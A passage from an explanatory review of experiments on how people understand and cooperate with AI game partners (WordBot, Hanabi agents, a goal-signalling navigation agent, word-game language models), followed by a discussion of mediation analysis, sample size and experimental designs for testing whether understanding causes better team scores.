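They then watched 11 people recruited at IBM play while thinking aloud, some of them in pairs. The most common kind of remark, 18 out of 100, was about an unexpected move by the AI. Some people found reasons for hints that were clearly unhelpful. Others blamed the AI immediately and were slow to accept that they might have misread it. People often changed their minds about the AI when they learned the secret word. Only two of the 100 remarks considered the game from the AI's point of view.

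The researchers used these remarks to write a survey for a larger experiment. In it, 89 online workers played 5 or 10 rounds as guessers, with up to five guesses per word, and then rated statements about WordBot. Gero and colleagues called those who won at least the median amount "winners" and the rest "losers". Higher numbers mean stronger agreement:

| Statement about WordBot | What the researchers found | Winners | Losers | p |
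|---|---|---|---|---|
| It adjusts its hints to your guesses | Rarely | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.02 |
| It remembers past games | No | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.01 |
| It knows about pop culture | No | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.16 |
| It knows about places | 35% of hints were bad | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.09 |
| It knows about food | 11% of hints were bad | 4.4 | 4.8 | 0.26 |
| It gives many synonyms | 29% of the time | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.62 |
| It gives many antonyms | 11% of the time | 3.5 | 4.6 | 0.01 |

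The losers overestimated WordBot's memory, its response to guesses and its use of antonyms. They also rated its knowledge of all three topics higher than the winners did, but the difference was not significant. So the study provides stronger evidence that weaker players misjudged how WordBot plays than that they misjudged its knowledge. On memory and response to guesses, the winners were unsure or only leaned towards the right answer.

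Mistakes like these could easily make a player lose the game. Suppose the secret word is "pepper" and the first hint is "hot". The player guesses "summer", and the next hint is "season". A player who thinks WordBot is responding to "summer" will try "spring", while one who knows that it usually ignores guesses will look for a word that fits both hints and may find "pepper".

However, the losers agreed more with all seven statements, and agreeing with any of them meant crediting WordBot with some ability or habit. People who tend to agree with survey statements would therefore appear to overestimate it. A strict correction for the seven comparisons would also require a p-value below about 0.007, and the smallest published values are 0.01.

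### Did understanding or winning come first?

Even if the difference is real, winning could have affected the answers, because the survey came after the last game. A player who loses all ten games sees five hints in each, or 50 in total, of which five or six should be antonyms. A player who wins every game on the second guess sees only 20 hints, of which about two should be antonyms. The losing player has good reason to agree more strongly that WordBot gives many antonyms.

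This can't explain all the results. Losers also saw more evidence that WordBot ignores wrong guesses, but they did worse on that question. Perhaps losing makes people look for patterns that don't exist. A player who can't see how the hints fit together may decide that they are responses to the guesses.

Another factor, such as how careful participants were, could have improved both the winners' play and their answers. A more careful participant would probably think harder about the hints and read the survey more closely. The participants' backgrounds seem less likely to explain the link, because win rates did not differ by age, education or whether people were native English speakers, and familiarity with word games, coding or machine learning did not predict them.

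People who played ten rounds understood WordBot no better than those who played five. Players may not have been steadily learning how it worked, although five extra rounds may be too few to show improvement. The winners may have started with better assumptions or formed them in the first few games.

*Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that researchers should also use the record of play to study mental models. In the "pepper" example, the guess "spring" suggests that the player thinks WordBot responds to guesses. Analyzing such guesses would show what players believed before they knew whether they had won, but researchers would still need to distinguish mistaken beliefs about WordBot from poor guesses.

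### Two Hanabi partners with similar scores

In Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards, people can feel that they understand one AI much better than another and still score about the same with both. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules, with Other-Play, which learned by reinforcement learning. Other-Play's training is meant to stop it from developing private signals, so that it can play with unfamiliar partners.

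Each of 29 people played three games with each partner, without knowing which was which. One aim was to test whether the AI designed for strangers would do better, but scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). People still preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it more reliable and said they understood it better. In the final survey, they favoured it on seven of eight questions and were split on which partner required more mental effort.

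Some people preferred SmartBot even though they did far better with Other-Play. Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in a game with Other-Play, and all three reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored a total of 70 points in three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

Understanding an AI may still affect the score despite this result. Siu and colleagues asked people how well they understood their partners but did not test them. Other-Play might also be the stronger player, so its skill could have made up for points lost through misunderstanding. It averaged about 24 points with a copy of itself in earlier work, compared with 15.8 with people.

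Some versions of Other-Play use colour clues to signal that they will discard their fifth card. A player is unlikely to discover this in three games but could learn it from one sentence. The researchers suggest a future experiment that varies what people know about their partner.

Experienced Hanabi players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while both groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. The researchers suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. The experts' knowledge of how people play may have led them to expect moves that Other-Play did not make.

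Frustration could also reduce the score. Some people reported little mental effort with Other-Play because they had given up on working with it, which would also keep them from learning much more about it. After Other-Play failed to act on several clues, one participant said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is".

People scored higher in the second set of games than in the first (p = 0.009). They had changed partners by then, so the gain can't have come entirely from getting to know one partner. Some of it probably came from practice at Hanabi or with the interface.

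### What predicts people's ratings of a partner

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment on what makes people rate an AI as a good teammate, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. Each of the 241 participants played Hanabi with two of eight AIs, playing four games with each, and the last three counted. They then rated each partner on teamwork, trust, predictability and how well each side understood the other's intentions. The researchers added these ratings together, so their main measure includes how well people felt they understood the AI.

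They correlated this teamwork rating with the team's score and with measures of how each AI played with other AIs. One of the eight, RandomBot, chose any legal move at random, so the researchers gave results with and without it:

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating, all eight AIs | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| AI's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
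| Variety of the AI's actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Discarding a card that the AI knows it could play | −0.45 | −0.20 |

The researchers measured variety by entropy, which has the standard form

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the share of moves in which the AI takes action a. An AI that discards on every turn has an entropy of zero. Entropy is highest when an AI uses all its actions equally often.

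According to the study's summary, the game score predicts preference less well than action variety, obvious mistakes and success with other AIs. This depends on whether RandomBot is included. RandomBot had the most varied actions and the worst ratings, so variety predicts ratings only when RandomBot is excluded. Discarding playable cards is a better predictor than the score only when RandomBot is included.

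The correlation of 0.30 for variety also comes from only seven values, one for each AI, however many people gave ratings. Anything else that the popular AIs had in common could produce it, so I would not conclude that people like variety for its own sake. The score is at a disadvantage in this comparison, because each person's average came from only three games and included a lot of luck.

People's reactions during play are more informative. People could press a button whenever their partner made a questionable move. Of the presses after the AI had played a card, 43% were for cards that the AI had enough information to identify as unplayable. Such moves were rare when the AIs played with each other, so people seem to have noticed them and objected.

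The experiment also showed that people can prefer a learned partner to one with handwritten rules. Participants gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained by Off-Belief Learning. The simplest version bases its moves on the game itself rather than on private signals, and the others build on this approach. People may have liked these agents because they didn't have to work out any private signals, but Siu and colleagues did not test whether people could predict these agents' moves more accurately.

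### Scales for perceived cooperation

For experiments that collect ratings, a tested questionnaire is better than new questions each time. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 items, such as whether the agent made its goals clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items about whether the person and the partner felt like a team and supported each other.

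In one of three validation studies, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners. On the six-point cooperativity scale, they rated another person 4.1 on average, a rule-based AI 3.7, and a learned AI that had trained only with the rule-based one 2.4. The students found out whether their partner was human after playing but before rating it. Knowing this might explain the small difference between the person and the rule-based AI, but not the large difference between the two AIs.

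The researchers did not compare these ratings with the Hanabi scores, but they recommend doing so in future. Students may have rated the learned AI poorly because they scored fewer points with it, or because they disliked how it played, whatever the score.

The scale measures something close to felt understanding. Ratings correlated with answers to a questionnaire about how transparent, understandable and predictable the AI seemed, at 0.76 for the rule-based AI and 0.62 for the learned one. An experimenter could use the scale, alongside a prediction test and the score, to find out whether a lesson makes the AI seem easier to work with.

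Students rated their own contribution almost the same with every partner, at 4.5 to 4.7 out of 6. Attig and colleagues think this may reflect people's general tendency to view themselves positively. People who blame the AI for every failure may also be slow to notice when they have misunderstood it.

### AI that takes people's beliefs into account

Designers can also build an AI that accounts for how people will interpret its actions. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes an early example in Hanabi, where rule-based agents use an explicit model of the human player. These agents averaged 15 points with people, while pairs of people on one online platform averaged 17.

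Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, trained an AI to account for what its human partner believes it intends to do. In their simple navigation game, a person and an AI move around a grid, and each can go to a star or a triangle. The two earn points if they reach the same shape without colliding. They can't talk, so each has to infer the other's goal from its movements.

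The researchers trained their agent, Belief-AI, as follows:

1. They recorded 190 people playing the game with assigned goals and trained a neural network to predict their next move. It was right 79% of the time for people it had not seen before. Assuming that people always take the shortest path was right only 45% of the time.
2. They used this network to model how a person would infer the AI's goal. The model assumes that people interpret the AI's moves as if another person had made them.
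3. They built a simulated partner that infers the AI's goal in this way and takes it into account when choosing its own moves.
4. They trained the AI with this partner by reinforcement learning, so it earned more reward when its moves led the partner to the same shape.

The second step uses Bayes' rule. Leaving out a term for how the game responds to moves, the person's belief about the AI's goal is

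P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) × P(move 1 | goal) × P(move 2 | goal) × …

In an invented example, the AI seems equally likely at first to be heading for the star or the triangle. It moves up, which a person would do 70% of the time when heading for the star but only 20% of the time when heading for the triangle. The chance that it is heading for the star rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or 78%. A second move with the same probabilities raises it to 92%. If the AI's first move suits both goals equally well, its human partner learns nothing about its goal and may set off for the wrong shape.

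The comparison agent, Behavior-AI, trained with a simulated partner that behaved like a person but did not try to infer the AI's goal. In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, 400 workers each played 30 games with one of five AIs. Teams with Belief-AI did best, scoring significantly higher than teams with Behavior-AI (p < 0.0001). They had the same advantage in another experiment with 300 workers, in which the two players moved around separate grids (p < 0.0001).

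In one layout, which the researchers chose to illustrate how Belief-AI differed from an AI trained only with itself, Belief-AI moved upwards at the start. This signalled that it was going to the star, and 10 of 12 people went there too. The self-trained AI moved downwards without making its goal clear, and 5 of 13 people reached the same shape as it did. In another layout, most of the AIs waited for the person to show a preference, and Belief-AI had almost no advantage over the self-trained AI.

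Belief-AI can therefore raise the score without teaching people anything lasting about itself. People only need to work out its goal in the current game, and it chooses moves that make this easier, so it does not have to explain the goal.

This works only if people notice the AI's movements. With a simulated partner that inferred the AI's goal, Belief-AI averaged a reward of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for Behavior-AI. With a simulated partner that did not infer the goal, Belief-AI did worse, at 0.58 compared with 0.63. Its success with real people suggests that many of them responded to its moves.

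The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from people recognising Belief-AI's goal. Yu and colleagues separately showed 300 other workers the first few moves of different AIs and asked where each AI was going. People got only about 55% to 60% right with ordinary AIs. They did significantly better with AIs that were explicitly rewarded in training for making their goals obvious, but those were not the agents that played the game with people. Asking players in a random sample of games where they thought Belief-AI was going would connect the two results.

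### Language models in word games

Word games are an obvious way to test language models as partners, because a good clue depends on how the other player connects words. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to several of the 25 words on the table. The clue "water" might point to both "bridge" and "glass", but only if the partner makes the same connections.

*Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024) describes how Codenames teams can fail when partners associate words differently. Most of the best agents at the time used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar they are. The guesser chose the words closest to the clue. Two agents with the same embedding played very well together, but agents with different embeddings usually played very badly. Language models were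 less effective than embeddings in this game at the time, though that may have changed. Even a partner with an excellent vocabulary can give a poor clue if it misjudges the other player's associations.

Experimenters could use the same game to test whether people learn an AI's associations. After several rounds, they could show players a new clue and ask which words the AI meant. They could then compare the accuracy of these predictions with the number of turns the team needed to find all the words.

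Some studies of language models in games do not put the model on the person's team. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a game in which players exchange hints about a code while an eavesdropper tries to work it out. In its small study with people, the AI played the eavesdropper. The results can therefore show how well people keep a secret from an AI, but not how well they cooperate with one. The paper offers the human data as a starting point for future work on coordination.

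*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) puts a person and a language-model agent on the same team in a real-time shared workspace. The agent has one component for inferring the person's state and another for communication. Because each side can adapt to what it infers about the other, it is harder to credit a better score to the person's understanding of the agent. The agent may instead have become better at understanding the person, so an experimenter would need to measure both.

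Another proposal, by Morrison and colleagues in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), is to study how people and AI understand each other using the game Wavelength. One player gives a clue to a hidden point on a scale between two opposites, such as "cold" and "hot", and the other guesses where it is. An advantage of the game is that a guess can be nearly right. If the clue is "coffee" and the AI puts it at 90 out of 100, a person who expected 80 understands the AI better than one who expected 40, and the experimenter can measure the difference before the team sees its score.

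## How to tell whether understanding caused a better score

Suppose that players who see explanations of an AI win more games than players who don't, and also do better on a quiz about it. It is tempting to conclude that they won because they understood the AI. But there are three separate claims here:

- The explanations raised the team score.
- The explanations raised understanding.
- The explanations raised the score by raising understanding.

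An experimenter who assigns explanations at random can compare the groups' scores and their quiz results. Concluding that the understanding measured by the quiz raised the scores requires extra assumptions or a different experiment.

The game studies differ in how close they come to testing whether understanding caused a better score. In the image-guessing game, Ray and colleagues measured the score but not understanding. In Minecraft, Paleja and colleagues measured understanding in one set of people and building times in another. Bowers and colleagues measured both understanding and performance in the same people, but they gave the quiz after the last round, and neither measure differed significantly between groups.

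### Two gains are not enough

In *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024) prove that showing a treatment changed an intermediate factor, such as understanding in a game study, can neither establish a causal mechanism nor rule one out without further assumptions. They also reviewed 487 empirical papers from three leading political science journals. A third of the papers tested a causal mechanism quantitatively, and about 40% of those showed only that the treatment changed an intermediate factor.

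An improvement in both understanding and score can't establish that the first caused the second, because players may learn about the AI, make no use of what they learned, and win more for another reason. In an image-guessing game, for example, explanations could contain extra clues about the hidden picture.

Understanding may have played a part even if the average effect on understanding is zero, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. Among Bowers and colleagues' participants without AI experience, those who got a document or practice scored 0.97 points higher on the quiz than the control group. Among those with AI experience, the same comparison showed a drop of 0.24 points. These subgroups are small, so the drop may be due to chance, but teaching could plausibly confuse some people while helping others.

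The shortcut is more useful if teaching never makes anyone's understanding worse, a case for which *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (Chetty and Imai, 2025) gives limits. If a lesson moves 10% of players from failing a quiz to passing it, the resulting gain in the knowledge that the quiz measures can raise the share of players who win by at most 10 percentage points. The limits still include zero, so they can show that a mechanism is small but not that it exists.

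### Multiplying two effects

Mediation analysis is the standard way to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, called the mediator. In its simplest form, it splits the effect of an explanation on the score into two parts:

Total effect = a × b + c′

Here a is the explanation's effect on understanding, and b is the effect of understanding on the score when the explanation stays the same. Their product is the indirect effect. The direct effect, c′, covers every other way the explanation changes the score, such as by giving extra clues, prompting greater effort or taking time to read.

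In the reconnaissance game, the document group scored 0.35 points higher on the quiz than the control group, so a is 0.35. Nobody has measured b. If we assume that each extra quiz point adds 100 points to the game score, the indirect effect would be 0.35 × 100 = 35 points. The document group scored 12 points higher in the game, so the direct effect would be 12 − 35 = −23 points. A negative direct effect could mean that the document made its readers too cautious. With so few people, though, all of these differences could be noise.

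Multiplying the averages also works only under certain conditions. The simplest is that a and b are the same for everybody. In this invented example, half the players are beginners and half are experts:

| | Gain in understanding (a) | Value of each point of understanding (b) | Indirect effect (a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 3 | −10, because they think too long | −30 |
| Experts | 0, because they know it already | 30 | 0 |
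| Average | 1.5 | 10 | −15 |

The average a times the average b is +15, but the true average indirect effect is −15. Two separate experiments, one showing that explanations raise understanding and one showing that understanding raises scores, therefore can't establish that explanations raise scores by raising understanding. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) point out in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* that both average effects can be positive while the average indirect effect is negative.

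### Random explanations don't make understanding random

The larger problem is estimating b. The experimenter randomly assigns who sees explanations, but not who understands them. Skilled players may learn how the AI behaves faster and also win more for reasons unrelated to the AI. *Description, prediction and causation* calls this the mediation paradox.

Here is an invented case in which understanding has no effect on winning at all. The explanations contain clues that raise everybody's win rate by 6 points, and they also happen to teach people something about the AI:

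| | Quiz score | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Less skilled, no explanations | 50% | 55% |
| More skilled, no explanations | 80% | 75% |
| Less skilled, explanations | 59% | 61% |
| More skilled, explanations | 89% | 81% |

Within each condition, players who score 30 points higher on the quiz have a win rate 20 percentage points higher, so each quiz point seems to raise the win rate by two-thirds of a percentage point. Explanations raise quiz scores by 9 points. An analyst would multiply 9 by two-thirds, get 6, and credit the entire gain in win rate to understanding.

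Measuring skill before the game would help researchers compare players of equal skill. But other factors arise only after players see the explanations. If explanations make the game more interesting, players may try harder, which could improve both their quiz results and their play. Even if researchers measure effort, they need further assumptions to estimate the indirect effect, which is the effect of explanations on play through understanding. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* reports simulations in which every method gave biased estimates when it left out factors that affected both the mediator (here, understanding) and the outcome.

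That paper recommends sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to make the result disappear. If a small difference in skill would be enough, the result is weak.

The statistics blog Data Colada lists reverse causation among the common faults of mediation analysis. For example, playing well could lead to a high score on a quiz taken afterwards. Testing understanding before play rules this out, but skilled players may still do better on both the test and the game.

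A more direct solution is to randomly encourage some people to gain more understanding, the mediator here. Imai and colleagues call this an encouragement design. A game study could pay a random half of the players for correct predictions about the AI during practice, then see whether they play better than the rest. This works only if the payment affects the score through understanding alone. If it also makes players try harder in the game, the estimate of understanding's effect will be too high.

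The choice of method can change the estimate a great deal. Chetty and Imai describe a study of how the sex of the second child in Taiwanese families affects the eldest daughter's chance of university admission. A standard mediation analysis estimated the part of this effect that works through family size at 0.22 percentage points. An analysis that used twin births as a source of random variation in family size estimated it at 2.24 percentage points, though with a much larger margin of error.

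### How many games and players

Even the simple claim that explanations raised the score needs a lot of data. Suppose an experimenter wants to confirm the gain in the image-guessing game, where players won 64.3% of games without explanations and 69.3% with them. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the gain is real. The number of games needed in each group is

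n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to 80% power. This gives about 1,390 games per group.

The formula treats every game as independent, but games by the same person tend to turn out alike. If each person plays m games and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, a comparison between groups of players needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many games. With 21 games each, about the average in Ray and colleagues' study, and an assumed correlation of 0.05, that factor is 2. The requirement in players looks like this:

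| Games per player | Players per group | Games per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 334 | 1,670 |
| 10 | 202 | 2,020 |
| 21 | 133 | 2,793 |
| 100 | 83 | 8,300 |

With fewer than 70 players per group, no number of games would be enough. So recruiting more people is usually better than having each person play longer. *Required sample size to detect mediation in 3-level implementation studies* reports a similar result for studies of organisations, where the number of organisations affected statistical power more than the sample sizes at lower levels did.

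Ray and colleagues needed far fewer games because they had the same people play with and without explanations. If explanations help everybody equally, that design needs only about 1,320 games per condition. But they had only 1,469 games in total, including those of workers who never saw an explanation. Even if those games had been split equally between the two conditions, the study would have had only slightly better than a 50% chance of detecting a true 5-point gain.

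This design can make the measured gain too small, because players keep what they learned from the explanations after the explanations stop. Practice could also make the gain too large, because players had already played a block of games without explanations before each block with them. Ray and colleagues looked for a practice effect among workers who never saw explanations and found no clear improvement.

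The reconnaissance study has the opposite problem, because it is easy to read too much into its null result. The document group scored 12 points more than the control group, with standard deviations of 140 and 236 and 20 people in each group. If those deviations describe differences between people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −113 to +137, so the document could have lowered scores by the equivalent of one and a half health points or raised them by the equivalent of nearly two.

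Bowers and colleagues label the figures as deviations of round scores, so they may measure variation between rounds instead of between people. The interval would then be narrower, but it would still run from about −49 to +73 even if each person's four rounds were unrelated. The hypothetical 35-point benefit of understanding falls well inside both intervals. If the deviations are between people, detecting a gain that small would take about 480 people per group.

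Mediation analysis seems to need fewer people than this. *Required Sample Size to Detect the Mediated Effect* (Fritz and MacKinnon, 2007) calculated sample sizes for six common tests. A trial protocol that uses these figures, *School-based group interpersonal therapy for adolescents with depression in Nepal*, gives a minimum of 148 people when a and b are both 0.26 in standardised units. *Career awareness as a mediator between communication skills and entrepreneurial tendencies* gives about 71 when both are around 0.39.

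A reasonable guess for b is 0.26, the average correlation between situation awareness and performance in the meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues. The indirect effect would then be 0.26 × 0.26, or about 0.07. Detecting a difference that small by comparing the groups' scores would take about 1,700 people. The mediation test needs only 148 because it also uses differences between players in the same group, which skill can distort. A significant indirect effect in a small study therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else explains why some players understand the AI better.

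### Subgroups chosen after the fact

A study may seem to show that only some players benefit, as in the Minecraft experiment, where Paleja and colleagues split people into experts and novices after collecting the data.

Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose explanations do nothing, and a researcher tries four ways of dividing players into two groups and tests each group separately. If those eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. In practice the tests would overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat. Choosing which conditions to compare gives the researcher more ways to find a significant result. In the Minecraft study, the novices' gain came from comparing status messages against no explanation, while the experts' loss came from combining both kinds of explanation.

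A claim that explanations help one group more than another also needs a test of the difference between the groups' gains. Suppose explanations save novices 30 seconds, give or take 25, and save experts 10 seconds, give or take 25. Only the novices' gain is statistically significant. But the difference between the two gains is 20 seconds, give or take about 35, so there is no good evidence that novices benefit more.

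Subgroups defined by what happens after explanations appear are less trustworthy than those defined by earlier results, such as solo building times, because random assignment no longer makes the later groups comparable. Ray and colleagues' comparison of games with correct and incorrect explanations has this weakness.

### Proposals for stronger experiments

The following designs are proposals, although each borrows from existing work. They test whether a gain behaves as it should if understanding caused it.

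One experiment could compare the effects of accurate information and irrelevant information of the same length. In the guessing game, some players would read that the AI answers "2" too often, while others would read about the history of image recognition. Both groups would spend equal time reading, so a difference in scores could not come from the reading itself. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* (Bullock and Green, 2021) similarly recommends studying mechanisms through experimental design instead of regressions on a measured mediator.

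A stronger test would give both groups useful facts, one group about the AI's counting and the other about its mistakes with colour. Each group should then do better in games where its own facts matter, a pattern that general skill or enthusiasm would not produce. Another group could get a plan, such as "don't ask how many", without the reason for it. If these players did just as well, the lesson worked by telling people what to do, and they did not need to understand the AI.

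All of these groups should take a test of understanding before play. *Psychological mechanisms linking a financial-literacy curriculum to scenario-based financial decision quality* recommends measuring mediators during an intervention instead of at the end, because this gives stronger evidence about causes. The test has to cover facts that players can use, such as the AI's tougher aircraft in the reconnaissance game.

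Experimenters could also replace the AI partway through with one that has different weaknesses but is equally good with people who know nothing about it, so that what players have learned no longer applies. Suppose taught players need 6 guesses with the original AI and untaught players need 7. If the lesson worked by teaching the AI's habits, the taught players should lose their advantage after the change and might do worse than the untaught ones until they adapt, but if it only made people more careful, they should keep the advantage. Bansal and colleagues' box-labelling experiment showed that an update can worsen results for people who have learned an AI's errors. Experimenters can avoid deception by telling everybody in advance that their partner may change.

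The experimenter could also stop some players from acting on what they know. *Ten Ways to Improve the Use of Statistical Mediation Analysis* calls this a blockage design. In the guessing game, the program would choose the questions and use the answers to rank the pictures, so the player's understanding could not affect the result. These are invented win rates:

| | Without a lesson | With a lesson | Gain |
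|---|---|---|---|
| Players choose freely | 64% | 70% | 6 points |
| The program chooses | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

If the gain remained when the program made every choice, it could not have come from players' decisions and would point to a fault in the experiment. In the reconnaissance game, the experimenter could lock only the AI's settings and leave people in control of their own aircraft. A gain could then come from another effect of the lesson, such as making players more cautious.

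Another way to block the mechanism is to make everyone's understanding equally good, for example by showing all players the AI's likely answer for every picture. A lesson about those answers should then add little. *Why are the Relatively Deprived Reluctant to Improve Themselves?* describes a psychology experiment that applied this principle by holding a belief at a high or low level, with the prediction that the original effect would shrink.

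Blocking requires many games, because showing that a gain is 5 points larger in one condition than in another takes about four times as many games in total as detecting a 5-point gain in one condition. With the win rates used earlier, that is about 11,000 games, and more if the same people play several games each. A smaller gain under blocking also doesn't prove that understanding caused the gain. The lesson might work mainly by motivating people, and motivation also matters less when players have fewer choices.

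Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, warn that even experiments that manipulate a mediator face threats largely specific to mediation. Rohrer and colleagues (2022) add that a single study can rarely settle a question about a process. Getting the predicted result from several of these designs would be more convincing than getting a very small p-value from one.

### A checklist for published studies

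1. Did the researchers assign explanations or lessons at random, or did players choose them?
2. Did the comparison group get something equally long and engaging?
3. Did the researchers test understanding directly, in the people who played, before the first game?
4. Did the test cover facts that could change a player's decisions?
5. How many people took part, and did the analysis allow for several games by the same person?
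6. If the result was not significant, does the confidence interval rule out a gain large enough to matter?
7. Did the researchers choose the subgroups in advance and test the difference between them?
8. Could the explanation have raised the score in another way, such as by giving clues, a ready-made plan or a reason to try harder?
9. If the researchers credit the gain to understanding, how did they rule out skill as the reason that some players both understood the AI and scored well?
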